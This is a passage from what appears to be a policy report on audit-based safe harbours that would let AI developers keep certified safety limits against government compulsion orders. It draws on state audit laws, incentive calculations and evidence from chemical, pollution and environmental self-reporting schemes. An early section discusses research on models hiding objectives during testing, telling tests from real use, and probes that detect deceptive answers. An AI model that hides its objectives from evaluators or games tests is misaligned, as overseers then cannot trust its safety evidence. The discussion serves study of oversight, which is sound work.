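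They are much warier of shielding developers. They think the case for a liability shield is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented. They write that a broad shield in return for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would leave almost everyone worse off. They were thinking of lawsuits, but the warning also applies to compulsion orders, because a developer could refuse an order from the armed forces on the basis of an audit that had checked very little.

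### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators set it tasks or attack its safeguards and record what it does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments expect too much of these tests, because laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so passing the tests does not rule out a hidden objective.

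One paper compares the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments seem to presuppose with the access that outside evaluators routinely get, and calls the difference the "audit gap". It also cites experiments in which researchers found information inside a model that its answers did not reveal. In one, a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply before the model began its answer. In another, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were more successful at finding its hidden objectives than a team without those tools. That team also had no access to the data, so the result supports deeper access in general more clearly than it supports the tools.

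The argument is right about proof, but a test can still change an auditor's estimate of the probability that a model has a hidden dangerous objective. Suppose that probability is 10% before the test, and that a model without such an objective always passes. If a model with one would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%. If it would pass just 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1%. The value of the test depends on how well models can hide such objectives, which researchers can study. Models in some experiments could already distinguish tests from real use, which is discouraging. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

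Seth and Sankarapu's account of what the laws demand is less convincing. They checked four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. One of the four was California's frontier developer law, SB 53, which they placed in their worst category. Yet SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk management framework and comply with it, and does not require anyone to certify that a model lacks hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish between satisfying a statute and verifying the safety claim behind it, so they have not simply misread the law. But much of the gap they describe seems to be between what a certificate establishes and what its readers will think it means. That would be a serious problem for a safe harbour because those readers include judges.

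Calder can avoid some of the difficulty because to justify its weapons limit it has to show that the model fails, and behavioural tests are good at showing this. If the model picks the wrong target 30 times in 1,000 realistic trials, Calder has strong evidence, whatever the tests fail to reveal about the model. It would be harder for the government to prove the model reliable. Even with no errors in 1,000 independent trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and higher if real combat differed from the trials. An audit is therefore better at supporting a refusal based on unreliability than a general claim that the developer's models are safe.

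Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial of methods that examine a model's internals, for claims that behavioural tests cannot support. The developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. An independent verifier would then try to reproduce three kinds of evidence inside secure hardware: results from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity; an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the refusals stop; and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The comparison would be particularly useful in a dispute like Calder's, because it could show that a refusal came from the training an order would undo.

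These methods are not ready to decide legal rights. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that, in experiments, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Verifiers could run the simpler checks today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they cannot yet run the full set on models above about 405 billion. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that developers could train a model to produce the expected internal pattern without making it any safer.

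### What the new audits would examine

Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a threshold of computing power. From 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

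The developer writes the framework. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), it must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does about that risk, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail.

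The audit mainly checks whether the policy exists and whether the company follows it. The auditor does not have to test the model independently or judge whether the company chose sensible thresholds. TechNet, an industry group, nevertheless objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. TechNet's objection would be stronger if auditors had to judge whether the policy was adequate. Checking whether a company followed its own policy is much closer to ordinary auditing, although a vaguely worded policy leaves the auditor little to check.

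The Senate text excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A framework written for Illinois therefore need not deal with lawful military operations, and its auditor would have no duty to examine a limit on them. Surveillance would fall outside the definition even without this exclusion, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An Illinois audit might support a refusal to remove safeguards against biological weapons, where the danger is that a criminal obtains the altered model, but it would have done little to support either of the limits Anthropic was defending in February.

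The penalties are modest for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the law also forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A published framework is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than a voluntary promise.

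California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors and leaves the content of the audit to other rules. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the state's registry, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's procedures, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for a year after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

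The scope of a Californian audit depends on the standard applied. A California Assembly analysis of the companion bill, SB 813, describes both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could come closer to judging whether a safety policy is adequate, since the state's designated verifiers are supposed to have expertise in assessing whether a model substantially exceeds the minimum requirements and achieves demonstrable results. Much will depend on standards that California has yet to write. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

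Voluntary arrangements might give evaluators better access sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator could in principle examine training runs, test results and release decisions as they happen, which resembles the third level of assurance. How closely depends on whether evaluators can choose what to look at and publish what they find. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, and might do so when the findings are unfavourable.

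The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September covers corporate governance: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor using those headings could confirm that a company has procedures and follows them without learning how its model behaves. The accord is also an odd basis for protection from government orders, since the president said he would name someone to oversee it.

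### When the developer rewrites its policy

A certificate describes a policy as it stood on a certain date, and the developer can change the policy the next day. A comprehensive rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests and safeguards increasingly capable models, took effect on 24 February 2026. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day. The timing was probably a coincidence, because a rewrite that large takes time to prepare, but it is a good test case for how a safe harbour would work when a policy changes during a dispute with the government.

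Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not affect the two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed, which were in separate terms of use. But if a safe harbour had existed, any certificate would have described a policy that Anthropic had just replaced.

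The best rule is probably to protect a limit only if it appears in both the audited and current versions of a developer's policy. Anthropic could have claimed protection for a promise it no longer kept if the law protected the audited version alone, and protecting the current version alone would let a developer add limits that no auditor had seen. Under the combined rule, a developer that loosened a limit would lose protection for the part it gave up, and one that tightened a limit would have to wait for an audit before the stricter part was protected. Unchanged limits would stay protected even if the developer edited other parts of the policy.

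That rule does not settle whether the whole policy needs a new audit. Suppose an auditor had judged Anthropic's safeguards adequate partly because the company promised to stop if they fell short. Removing that promise would weaken the judgement, even if the wording of every other safeguard stayed the same. Corrections and clearer wording need no review, but deleting a commitment the auditor relied on should require one. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed threshold for when a change requires recertification. Under the Illinois Senate text, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but need not bring its next annual audit forward.

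The new pause condition is also harder to audit than the old one. An auditor still has to assess Anthropic's safeguards, but now also has to decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead. That depends partly on rival companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic's auditor will not be allowed to inspect. Developers may have good reasons for conditions like this, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. But an auditor cannot determine whether a company has kept its promise without knowing whether the condition holds.

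If a company has recently loosened its safety policy, the government's lawyers could also argue that a company that relaxes its commitments in order to keep up with competitors should be able to relax them for national defence. That argument is fair for the commitment the company relaxed, but much weaker for a limit it has kept through every revision. An auditor could document that history for a court.

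### Refusals based on ethics or civil liberties

Calder's weapons limit rests largely on the model's unreliability, so much of the reason for it would disappear if later versions stopped picking wrong targets. But Calder's objection to profiling Americans gets stronger as the model improves, because a more reliable model makes mass surveillance cheaper and more accurate. No benchmark result could therefore show that Calder should drop its ban on profiling.

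An auditor can still examine the facts behind the objection. Testers could measure how often the model links supposedly anonymous location records to the right person, and what it would cost to do this for a million people. They could also check whether Calder's objection is sincere. If Calder adopted the ban before the order arrived, refused the same work for data brokers willing to pay, and never made a secret exception, a court could be fairly confident that the objection was not a bargaining tactic. These findings would not establish that the government's programme is wrong.

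Judging whether a weapon is reliable enough also involves values. An auditor can report that a model chooses the wrong target in 2% of trials, but whether 2% is too high depends on how often soldiers make the same mistake, how many lives the system might save, and what risk to bystanders people are willing to accept. Somebody other than the auditor has to set the threshold for weapons, and Congress could do so in the statute. Most of the disagreement over surveillance would remain even if an auditor's measurements were perfect.

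A safe harbour could protect ethical refusals on the weaker ground that the company is sincere, consistent and open about them. But a company that sincerely objected to working with the navy would then qualify as easily as one that objected to mass surveillance, and an auditor would have no basis for telling a judge which deserved protection. If Congress put surveillance on its list of protected objections, the auditor would only have to check whether Calder had kept to its ban.

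## How the scheme could reward paperwork, and what would counter it

Suppose a rival applies for the same certificate as Calder. Calder spends two years training its model to wait for a person's confirmation and testing whether it does. The rival hires consultants, who produce a policy, some release checklists and the minutes of safety meetings, but it doesn't change its model. The rival is engaging in paper compliance, which means producing documents and procedures that satisfy a reviewer without reducing the risk they address. If auditors pass both companies, Calder has spent far more for the same protection and may copy its rival next time.

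### What real safety work is worth to a developer

A developer that cares only about the certificate would compare the cost of each approach with its chance of passing. Let V be what the protection is worth to it in money. Real safety work passes the audit with probability p(real) and costs c(real), so on average it earns the developer p(real) × V − c(real). Paper compliance earns p(paper) × V − c(paper). Real work therefore pays more only if

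(p(real) − p(paper)) × V > c(real) − c(paper)

The left side is the value of the better chance of passing, and the right side is the extra cost of doing the work properly.

Some invented figures show how easily paperwork can be more profitable than real work. Suppose Calder sees a 5% chance of receiving an order that would cost it $4 billion in customers and staff, which makes V $200 million. Real work costs $100 million and passes 95% of the time, while paperwork costs $10 million and passes 80% of the time. Real work's higher pass rate is worth $30 million (0.15 × $200 million) but costs an extra $90 million. Real work would be more profitable only if auditors passed paperwork less than 50% of the time.

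Congress might try to fix this by making the protection more valuable, for instance by extending it to more kinds of order. The table shows Calder's average gain, in millions of dollars, at different values of V.

| Value of protection | Real work | Paper that passes 95% of the time | Paper that passes 80% | Paper that passes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −52.5 | 37.5 | 30 | 10 |
| 200 | 90 | 180 | 150 | 70 |
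| 600 | 470 | 560 | 470 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 940 | 790 | 390 |

If auditors cannot tell a paper policy from real safety work, the paper policy stays $90 million more profitable however valuable the protection becomes. If they can tell them apart slightly, so that paper policies pass 80% of the time, a paper policy is the best choice when the protection is worth between $12.5 million and $600 million, and real work is the best choice only above that. A bigger reward would therefore attract more applicants, most of them with paper policies, unless the audits improved first.

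A harsher audit is not necessarily a better one. Suppose a tougher auditor passes only half of the applicants who have only paperwork, but also fails more of the careful ones, passing 80% of them. The gap in pass rates is then 30 percentage points, worth $60 million, and paperwork is still the more profitable choice.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers have other reasons to make their models safe. They lose customers after accidents, and many of their staff care about the work. If those benefits were worth $60 million to Calder, the two approaches would be equally worthwhile at the original pass rates, and a slightly better audit would make safety work the better choice. The certificate only has to cover the part of the cost of safety work that these other benefits don't.

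A penalty for faking could also close the gap. If investigators exposed one in five of the developers that tried paper compliance, an average penalty of $300 million would add $60 million to the expected cost of faking. That penalty equals 300 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single violation, so it is not absurd. But it depends on someone detecting the fakery, and investigators will also accuse some honest developers with disorganized records. Rewards for whistleblowers would probably help more than larger fines, because employees usually know whether a safety process is real.

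### Effort goes where the auditor looks

Safety work consists of many tasks, and an auditor can measure only some of them. The calculation so far has treated it as a single thing that a developer either does or fakes.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. When a job has several tasks, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others, so an employer who cannot measure something important may do better to pay no bonus at all. For example, a school that pays teachers by exam results may get more exam practice and less of everything else.

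Calder's measurable tasks include running the listed tests before each release and keeping records of decisions. An auditor would find it much harder to measure how diligently Calder's engineers look for unlisted dangers, or how readily its managers listen to an employee with bad news. If the protection is valuable and depends on the measurable tasks, Calder has a reason to move its best people to them. It could then earn its certificate honestly and still be less safe than before it applied.

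This is probably the best economic argument for Liccardo's amendment. The amendment resembles a fixed wage because it would have protected developers without testing them. Although it would not have made any developer safer, it would not have led developers to shift their effort towards the auditor's checklist.

Unpredictable tests are a partial remedy. An auditor could choose test topics from a long list and tell Calder which ones only afterwards, so that Calder would have to prepare for all of them. Ball's principle of matching protection to the audit would also help, because good results on one task would not earn protection for a limit that the auditor had not tested. Neither remedy helps with work that nobody knows how to measure, and some of that work matters a great deal, which is a reason to keep the reward modest.

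### Developers that don't need the protection, and developers that would abuse it

A compulsion safe harbour would appeal to fewer developers than a liability safe harbour, which attracts nearly every company because nearly all fear being sued. A developer willing to sell its model for any lawful use would gain almost nothing from protection against an order to do so, so the scheme gives it almost no reason to improve its safety. The incentive is strongest for developers already inclined to refuse some work, and those may well be among the more careful ones.

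The safe harbour might have some value, V, even to a developer willing to go along with government requests. Such a developer may be comfortable with this administration's requests but not the next one's, or may dislike retraining a model on somebody else's schedule. But a small V would justify the paperwork but not real safety work. The remedy is to make the audits compulsory for large developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. The safe harbour would then only have to stop the government from undoing what the law already requires, which seems a sounder basis for it than rewarding safety.

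Other developers may value the protection too much. A restriction is very easy to write, and once the law protects it, the government has to bargain for its removal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the autumn talks and kept the two it cared about, as usually happens in negotiations. Under a safe harbour that covered every audited term, a more cynical company could certify a dozen restrictions it did not care about and charge the government to remove them one at a time. The most lucrative would be a clause requiring the company's approval for each new use, because it could charge for every exception. Emil Michael complained about having to call Anthropic in real time, and such a clause would let a company profit from those calls.

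A statutory list of protected limits would remove most of these bargaining chips, but a developer could still draft a listed limit too broadly. For example, a ban on models that choose targets without a person's approval addresses a danger that testers can measure, but a ban on "any system that may contribute to targeting" could also cover maps, weather forecasts and fuel deliveries. The auditor could be asked to certify only the part of a limit that the evidence supports. Calder's data on wrong targets would then justify the narrow ban and leave the rest of the broad one unprotected.

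Congress could also end the protection for any limit that a developer has offered to waive for money. This goes further than penalising exceptions already made, since an offer alone would count. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a company can hide the price of a waiver in the price of the whole contract. It might also punish developers for improving their models. Amodei, for example, offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons reliable. A developer that is paid for such research and relaxes a limit because its model has improved should not lose protection. A court would therefore have to decide whether a developer was willing to relax a limit because the evidence had changed or only because it was offered more money.

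If a company refuses to do surveillance work for the government, checking whether it also refuses the same work for data brokers would reveal some cases where the refusal is a bargaining tactic. This check would be almost useless for autonomous weapons, because governments are almost the only buyers.

### Compliance programmes that changed little

American law has long reduced penalties for companies that can show they have an effective compliance programme, so there is some evidence on what such rewards achieve. Krawiec reviewed it in 2003 in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, and argued that the outward signs of an effective programme are "easily mimicked" and that courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, particularly after something has gone wrong.

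She found only three large studies that tested whether the programmes recommended by the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations deter lawbreaking, and none found that they do. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law, the kind that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers suspected that the programmes were for show. The correlation could also arise because companies in trouble have the most reason to set up a programme, so it does not show that the programmes made anything worse.

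The evidence on codes of conduct is just as discouraging. In the most careful study Krawiec describes, a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies and concluded that the companies' codes changed behaviour only "on very rare occasions". That study relied on employees' self-reports. Some other studies found an effect, but many of them were based on answers to hypothetical dilemmas or opinions of the code.

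For a safe harbour, the more worrying part of her article is about judges. The Supreme Court lets employers defend some harassment claims by showing, among other things, that they took reasonable care to prevent it. The Court never said that a written policy was enough to prove reasonable care, but some lower courts accepted a policy and a complaints procedure as sufficient. Some employers escaped liability even for repeated and severe harassment. A judge in Calder's case might similarly treat the certificate as proof that the company was careful, without asking what the auditor had tested. Congress could require each certificate to list what the auditor tested and what it accepted without testing, which would at least show the judge the gaps.

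Krawiec also points out that even a company whose managers are committed to obeying the law has to pay for the expected procedures, in case something goes wrong and a court asks for them. If auditors mostly read documents, a careful developer with untidy records could do worse than a careless one with tidy records, and p(paper) would exceed p(real). Large developers can afford both the safety work and the records, but a small one might have to choose between them.

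Most of the programmes she reviewed were internal, and nobody from outside tested whether they worked. Her evidence is therefore a strong reason not to reward developers for having a policy, but a weaker reason not to reward them for results that an independent tester has reproduced.

### The chemical industry's experiment without sanctions

The US chemical industry tried something closer to an AI safety policy. In 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation, its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves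 each year. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Their sample included 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms. Because large plants pollute more than small ones, they compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

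Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they were slower, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' reductions. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and after 1990 companies outside the programme improved faster.

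The findings call for caution because toxic emissions were only part of what the codes covered, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier. The models also explained little of the variation between firms. But the study is large, and it measured pollution rather than whether companies had adopted the right procedures.

King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. A careless AI developer might likewise want a safety certificate mainly to reassure customers, and only secondarily for protection from the Pentagon. Grading the certificates, rather than issuing a single pass, would make such a developer easier to distinguish from better ones. But the grades would be only as good as the audits, and developers would press for a generous scale.

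Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the consequences of failed self-regulation often fall on the industry rather than on the individual firm. If a certified developer caused a disaster, Congress might repeal the safe harbour for everyone. Each developer would therefore bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and would have good reason to want its competitors audited properly.

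Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research crediting that industry's safety institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies and less competition. The institute could also hand its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that a scheme may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

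Responsible Care later moved towards mandatory compliance and auditing, according to Basta in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance, and that a federal report credited research he did with Lenox with helping Responsible Care improve. But outside checks are useful only if auditors have reason to report truthfully, and the usual way of hiring them discourages honesty.

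### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could decertify auditors caught filing false reports.

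Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 of these plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
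- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

Under the old system the audits were close to worthless. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The reported figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it would usually have cost to take the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

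The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

The change would reverse the result of the calculation for Calder. Under the old rules, roughly 65% of the readings that broke the limit passed as compliant, compared with about 14% under the new ones. Both figures assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. If those were Calder's chances of passing with paperwork alone, the extra value of real work would rise from $60 million to $162 million. Real work would cost an extra $90 million, so it would be more profitable than paperwork only under the new rules. The numbers are unlikely to carry over exactly from factory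 chimneys to AI models, but they suggest how much the arrangement for hiring auditors can matter.

The effect on pollution was more modest. Plants under the new system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they expected the regulator to act on honest audits. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

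A safe harbour should revoke the certificate of a developer that fails its audit, not just ask for an improvement plan. It should also stop developers from choosing their own auditors. California bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but auditors still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Assigning auditors from a licensed pool and paying them from a levy on all developers in the scheme would remove that incentive.

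Copying the rest of the experiment would be harder. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms, each of which could learn a plant's layout in a day. AI may have only a few qualified auditors, and they would need months to understand one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to invest in learning about a client. Longer assignments save money, but an auditor that spends years inside a company may come to share its point of view.

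Repeat checks also need a question with a right answer. A second team can ask Calder's model to fire without confirmation another thousand times and compare the results. But if the auditor finds that Calder's policy is adequate, a second team can only offer another opinion. Paying auditors to agree on such a question would reward the conventional view, which might be wrong. This is another reason to limit the auditor to findings that others can reproduce.

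The researchers introduced the changes as a package and could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise them. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest change, such as random assignment, might get much less benefit. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and checkers might have learned to collude over a longer period.

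### A government that would like the audit to fail

In Gujarat the regulator wanted accurate audits, and in nuclear power the regulator was ready to punish bad operators. Both schemes worked because a government supported accurate assessment. A safe harbour from compulsion orders might not have that support, because the certificate restricts the government itself. If the Pentagon wants a developer's model, it benefits when the developer fails its audit, even if the developer should have passed.

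Officials could put pressure on the auditor through its government contracts as well as by threatening its licence. The large accounting firms that might audit AI developers also earn money from federal agencies. Even if no official said anything, a partner might hesitate to sign a certificate that kept a model from the Pentagon while the firm was bidding for a Pentagon contract.

This kind of pressure would discourage safety work just as lenient auditing does, because a developer that expects to fail for political reasons has little reason to pay for the work. Suppose auditors are as strict with paperwork as they were under Gujarat's reformed system, passing it 14% of the time, but official pressure cuts the pass rate for real work from 95% to 50%. The better odds of passing with real work are then worth $72 million to Calder, less than the extra $90 million that the work costs.

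Congress could require auditors to publish their contacts with officials and could bar firms with large defence contracts from auditing developers, though the ban would shrink an already small pool of auditors. The levy should fund the audits, because an administration could hold back an annual appropriation. A licensing board outside Commerce and the Pentagon, with members on fixed terms, would also help, at least until a president had appointed most of them. Alternatively, Congress could recognise auditors licensed by California or another state, whom federal officials could not threaten as easily. Developers might then look for the most lenient state, so Congress would have to set a minimum standard.

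An administration could also shape the standard. It could make the tests so demanding that no developer passed, or define a safe model as one that is reliably available for national defence, so that a refusal would count as a failure. That definition is plausible because the D.C. Circuit majority has already accepted that Claude's trained-in refusals can count as a risk to the systems that use it. The statute could rule out that definition and keep the old standard in force until a new one had been through public consultation. It could also assign the drafting to a technical body outside government. But developers employ most of the people who understand the subject, so the body might write a standard that suited developers and could be met through paperwork alone.

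Even if the audit held up, officials could still designate the developer a supply-chain risk, and they would do so sooner if the safe harbour blocked only compulsion orders. The developer could then be worse off than with no protection, because a company that obeys a rated order is at least paid for its work and keeps its other customers.

The prospect of retaliation also lowers the value of the protection. If officials could still inflict half of Calder's $4 billion loss by other means, V would fall to $100 million. Even with auditing as good as Gujarat's, real work would then be worth an extra $81 million but cost an extra $90 million. A rule against designating a developer for a protected refusal would therefore make the scheme fairer and may also be needed to preserve the safety incentive.

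A safe harbour cannot make an agency buy from a company it dislikes. Congress could require agencies to report and explain every contract they end with a certified developer, so that members of Congress could look for a pattern. But officials would word their explanations carefully, and the reports might become another form of paper compliance.

### Whether a poor audit is better than none

Despite these problems, there is a case for going ahead with imperfect audits, because wrongly passing a careless developer may do less harm under a compulsion safe harbour than under a liability one. A liability safe harbour could leave someone injured by the model without compensation, whereas a compulsion safe harbour would let the developer refuse a government order. If the order was to remove a real safeguard against biological weapons, the safeguard is worth keeping even if the rest of the company's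 safety policy is a sham. The auditor's mistake would do serious harm mainly when the government badly needs the model and cannot get another, and an emergency override could deal with most of those cases.

Imperfect audits can also improve behaviour. Auditors in Gujarat's reformed system still reported too many readings just under the limit (39% of their particle readings, against 14% of the repeat readings), but pollution fell. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive.

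A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes people less vigilant. Customers may stop asking questions, and legislators may decide they have dealt with the problem. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a programme can attract poor performers without improving them much. The danger of false reassurance is smaller if the certificate protects a developer only from compulsion orders, so that lawsuits and other safety laws still apply.

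The scheme's value also depends on how much a judge or general could learn from a certificate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 applicants do real safety work and the rest only produce paperwork. If audits pass 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, about 34% of certified developers do real safety work, barely more than the 30% among all applicants. Congress would be paying for audits and getting almost the same result as Liccardo's amendment, which cost nothing to administer. If audits pass only 14% of the second group, the share rises to about 74%, and a certified developer's refusal deserves some deference.

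So imperfect audits are worth having if they can separate the two groups reasonably well, but nobody yet knows whether AI audits can. Congress could find out before relying on them. Once the Illinois audits begin, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and publish how often it disagreed with the first team. Until those results are in, the safe harbour could cover only a few safeguards whose effect testers can reproduce, such as a model's refusal to help make biological weapons.

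## Safe harbours from liability and penalties in other industries

American law has offered companies liability safe harbours, or similar protections, in exchange for good behaviour in fields including pollution, copyright and counter-terrorism. Several have run for 20 years or more, long enough to show what companies do to qualify and what makes them lose the protection.

### Violations that companies report themselves

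Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. An environmental fine usually has two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the rest recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the law. According to EPA, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. The conditions include finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, reporting it within 21 days and normally fixing it within 60. A company that finds the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions still has the gravity part cut by 75%. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeats of the same violation at the same site within three years.

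Under EPA's Audit Policy, the company does most of the checking, and a web portal processes routine reports automatically. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA’s Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports another 957 in fiscal 2025. Pritzlaff (2025), in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, tells enforcement staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits. Staff now need approval from the head of enforcement before they can seek a third-party audit in a settlement. EPA is therefore relying more on what companies report about themselves and less on outside auditors.

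Companies may disclose many violations without disclosing the ones that matter. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17% of the others. The average proposed fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 per disclosed violation and $17,800 per violation in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. A few very large cases account for much of the disclosed total. GTE, a telephone company, reported 600 violations, most of them failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But the pattern holds even if each case is counted only once.

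The way the policy reduces fines may explain this. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that EPA would find the violation without help. A company that reports pays only the part based on its gains, F(1 − x). One that keeps quiet pays pF on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

x > 1 − p

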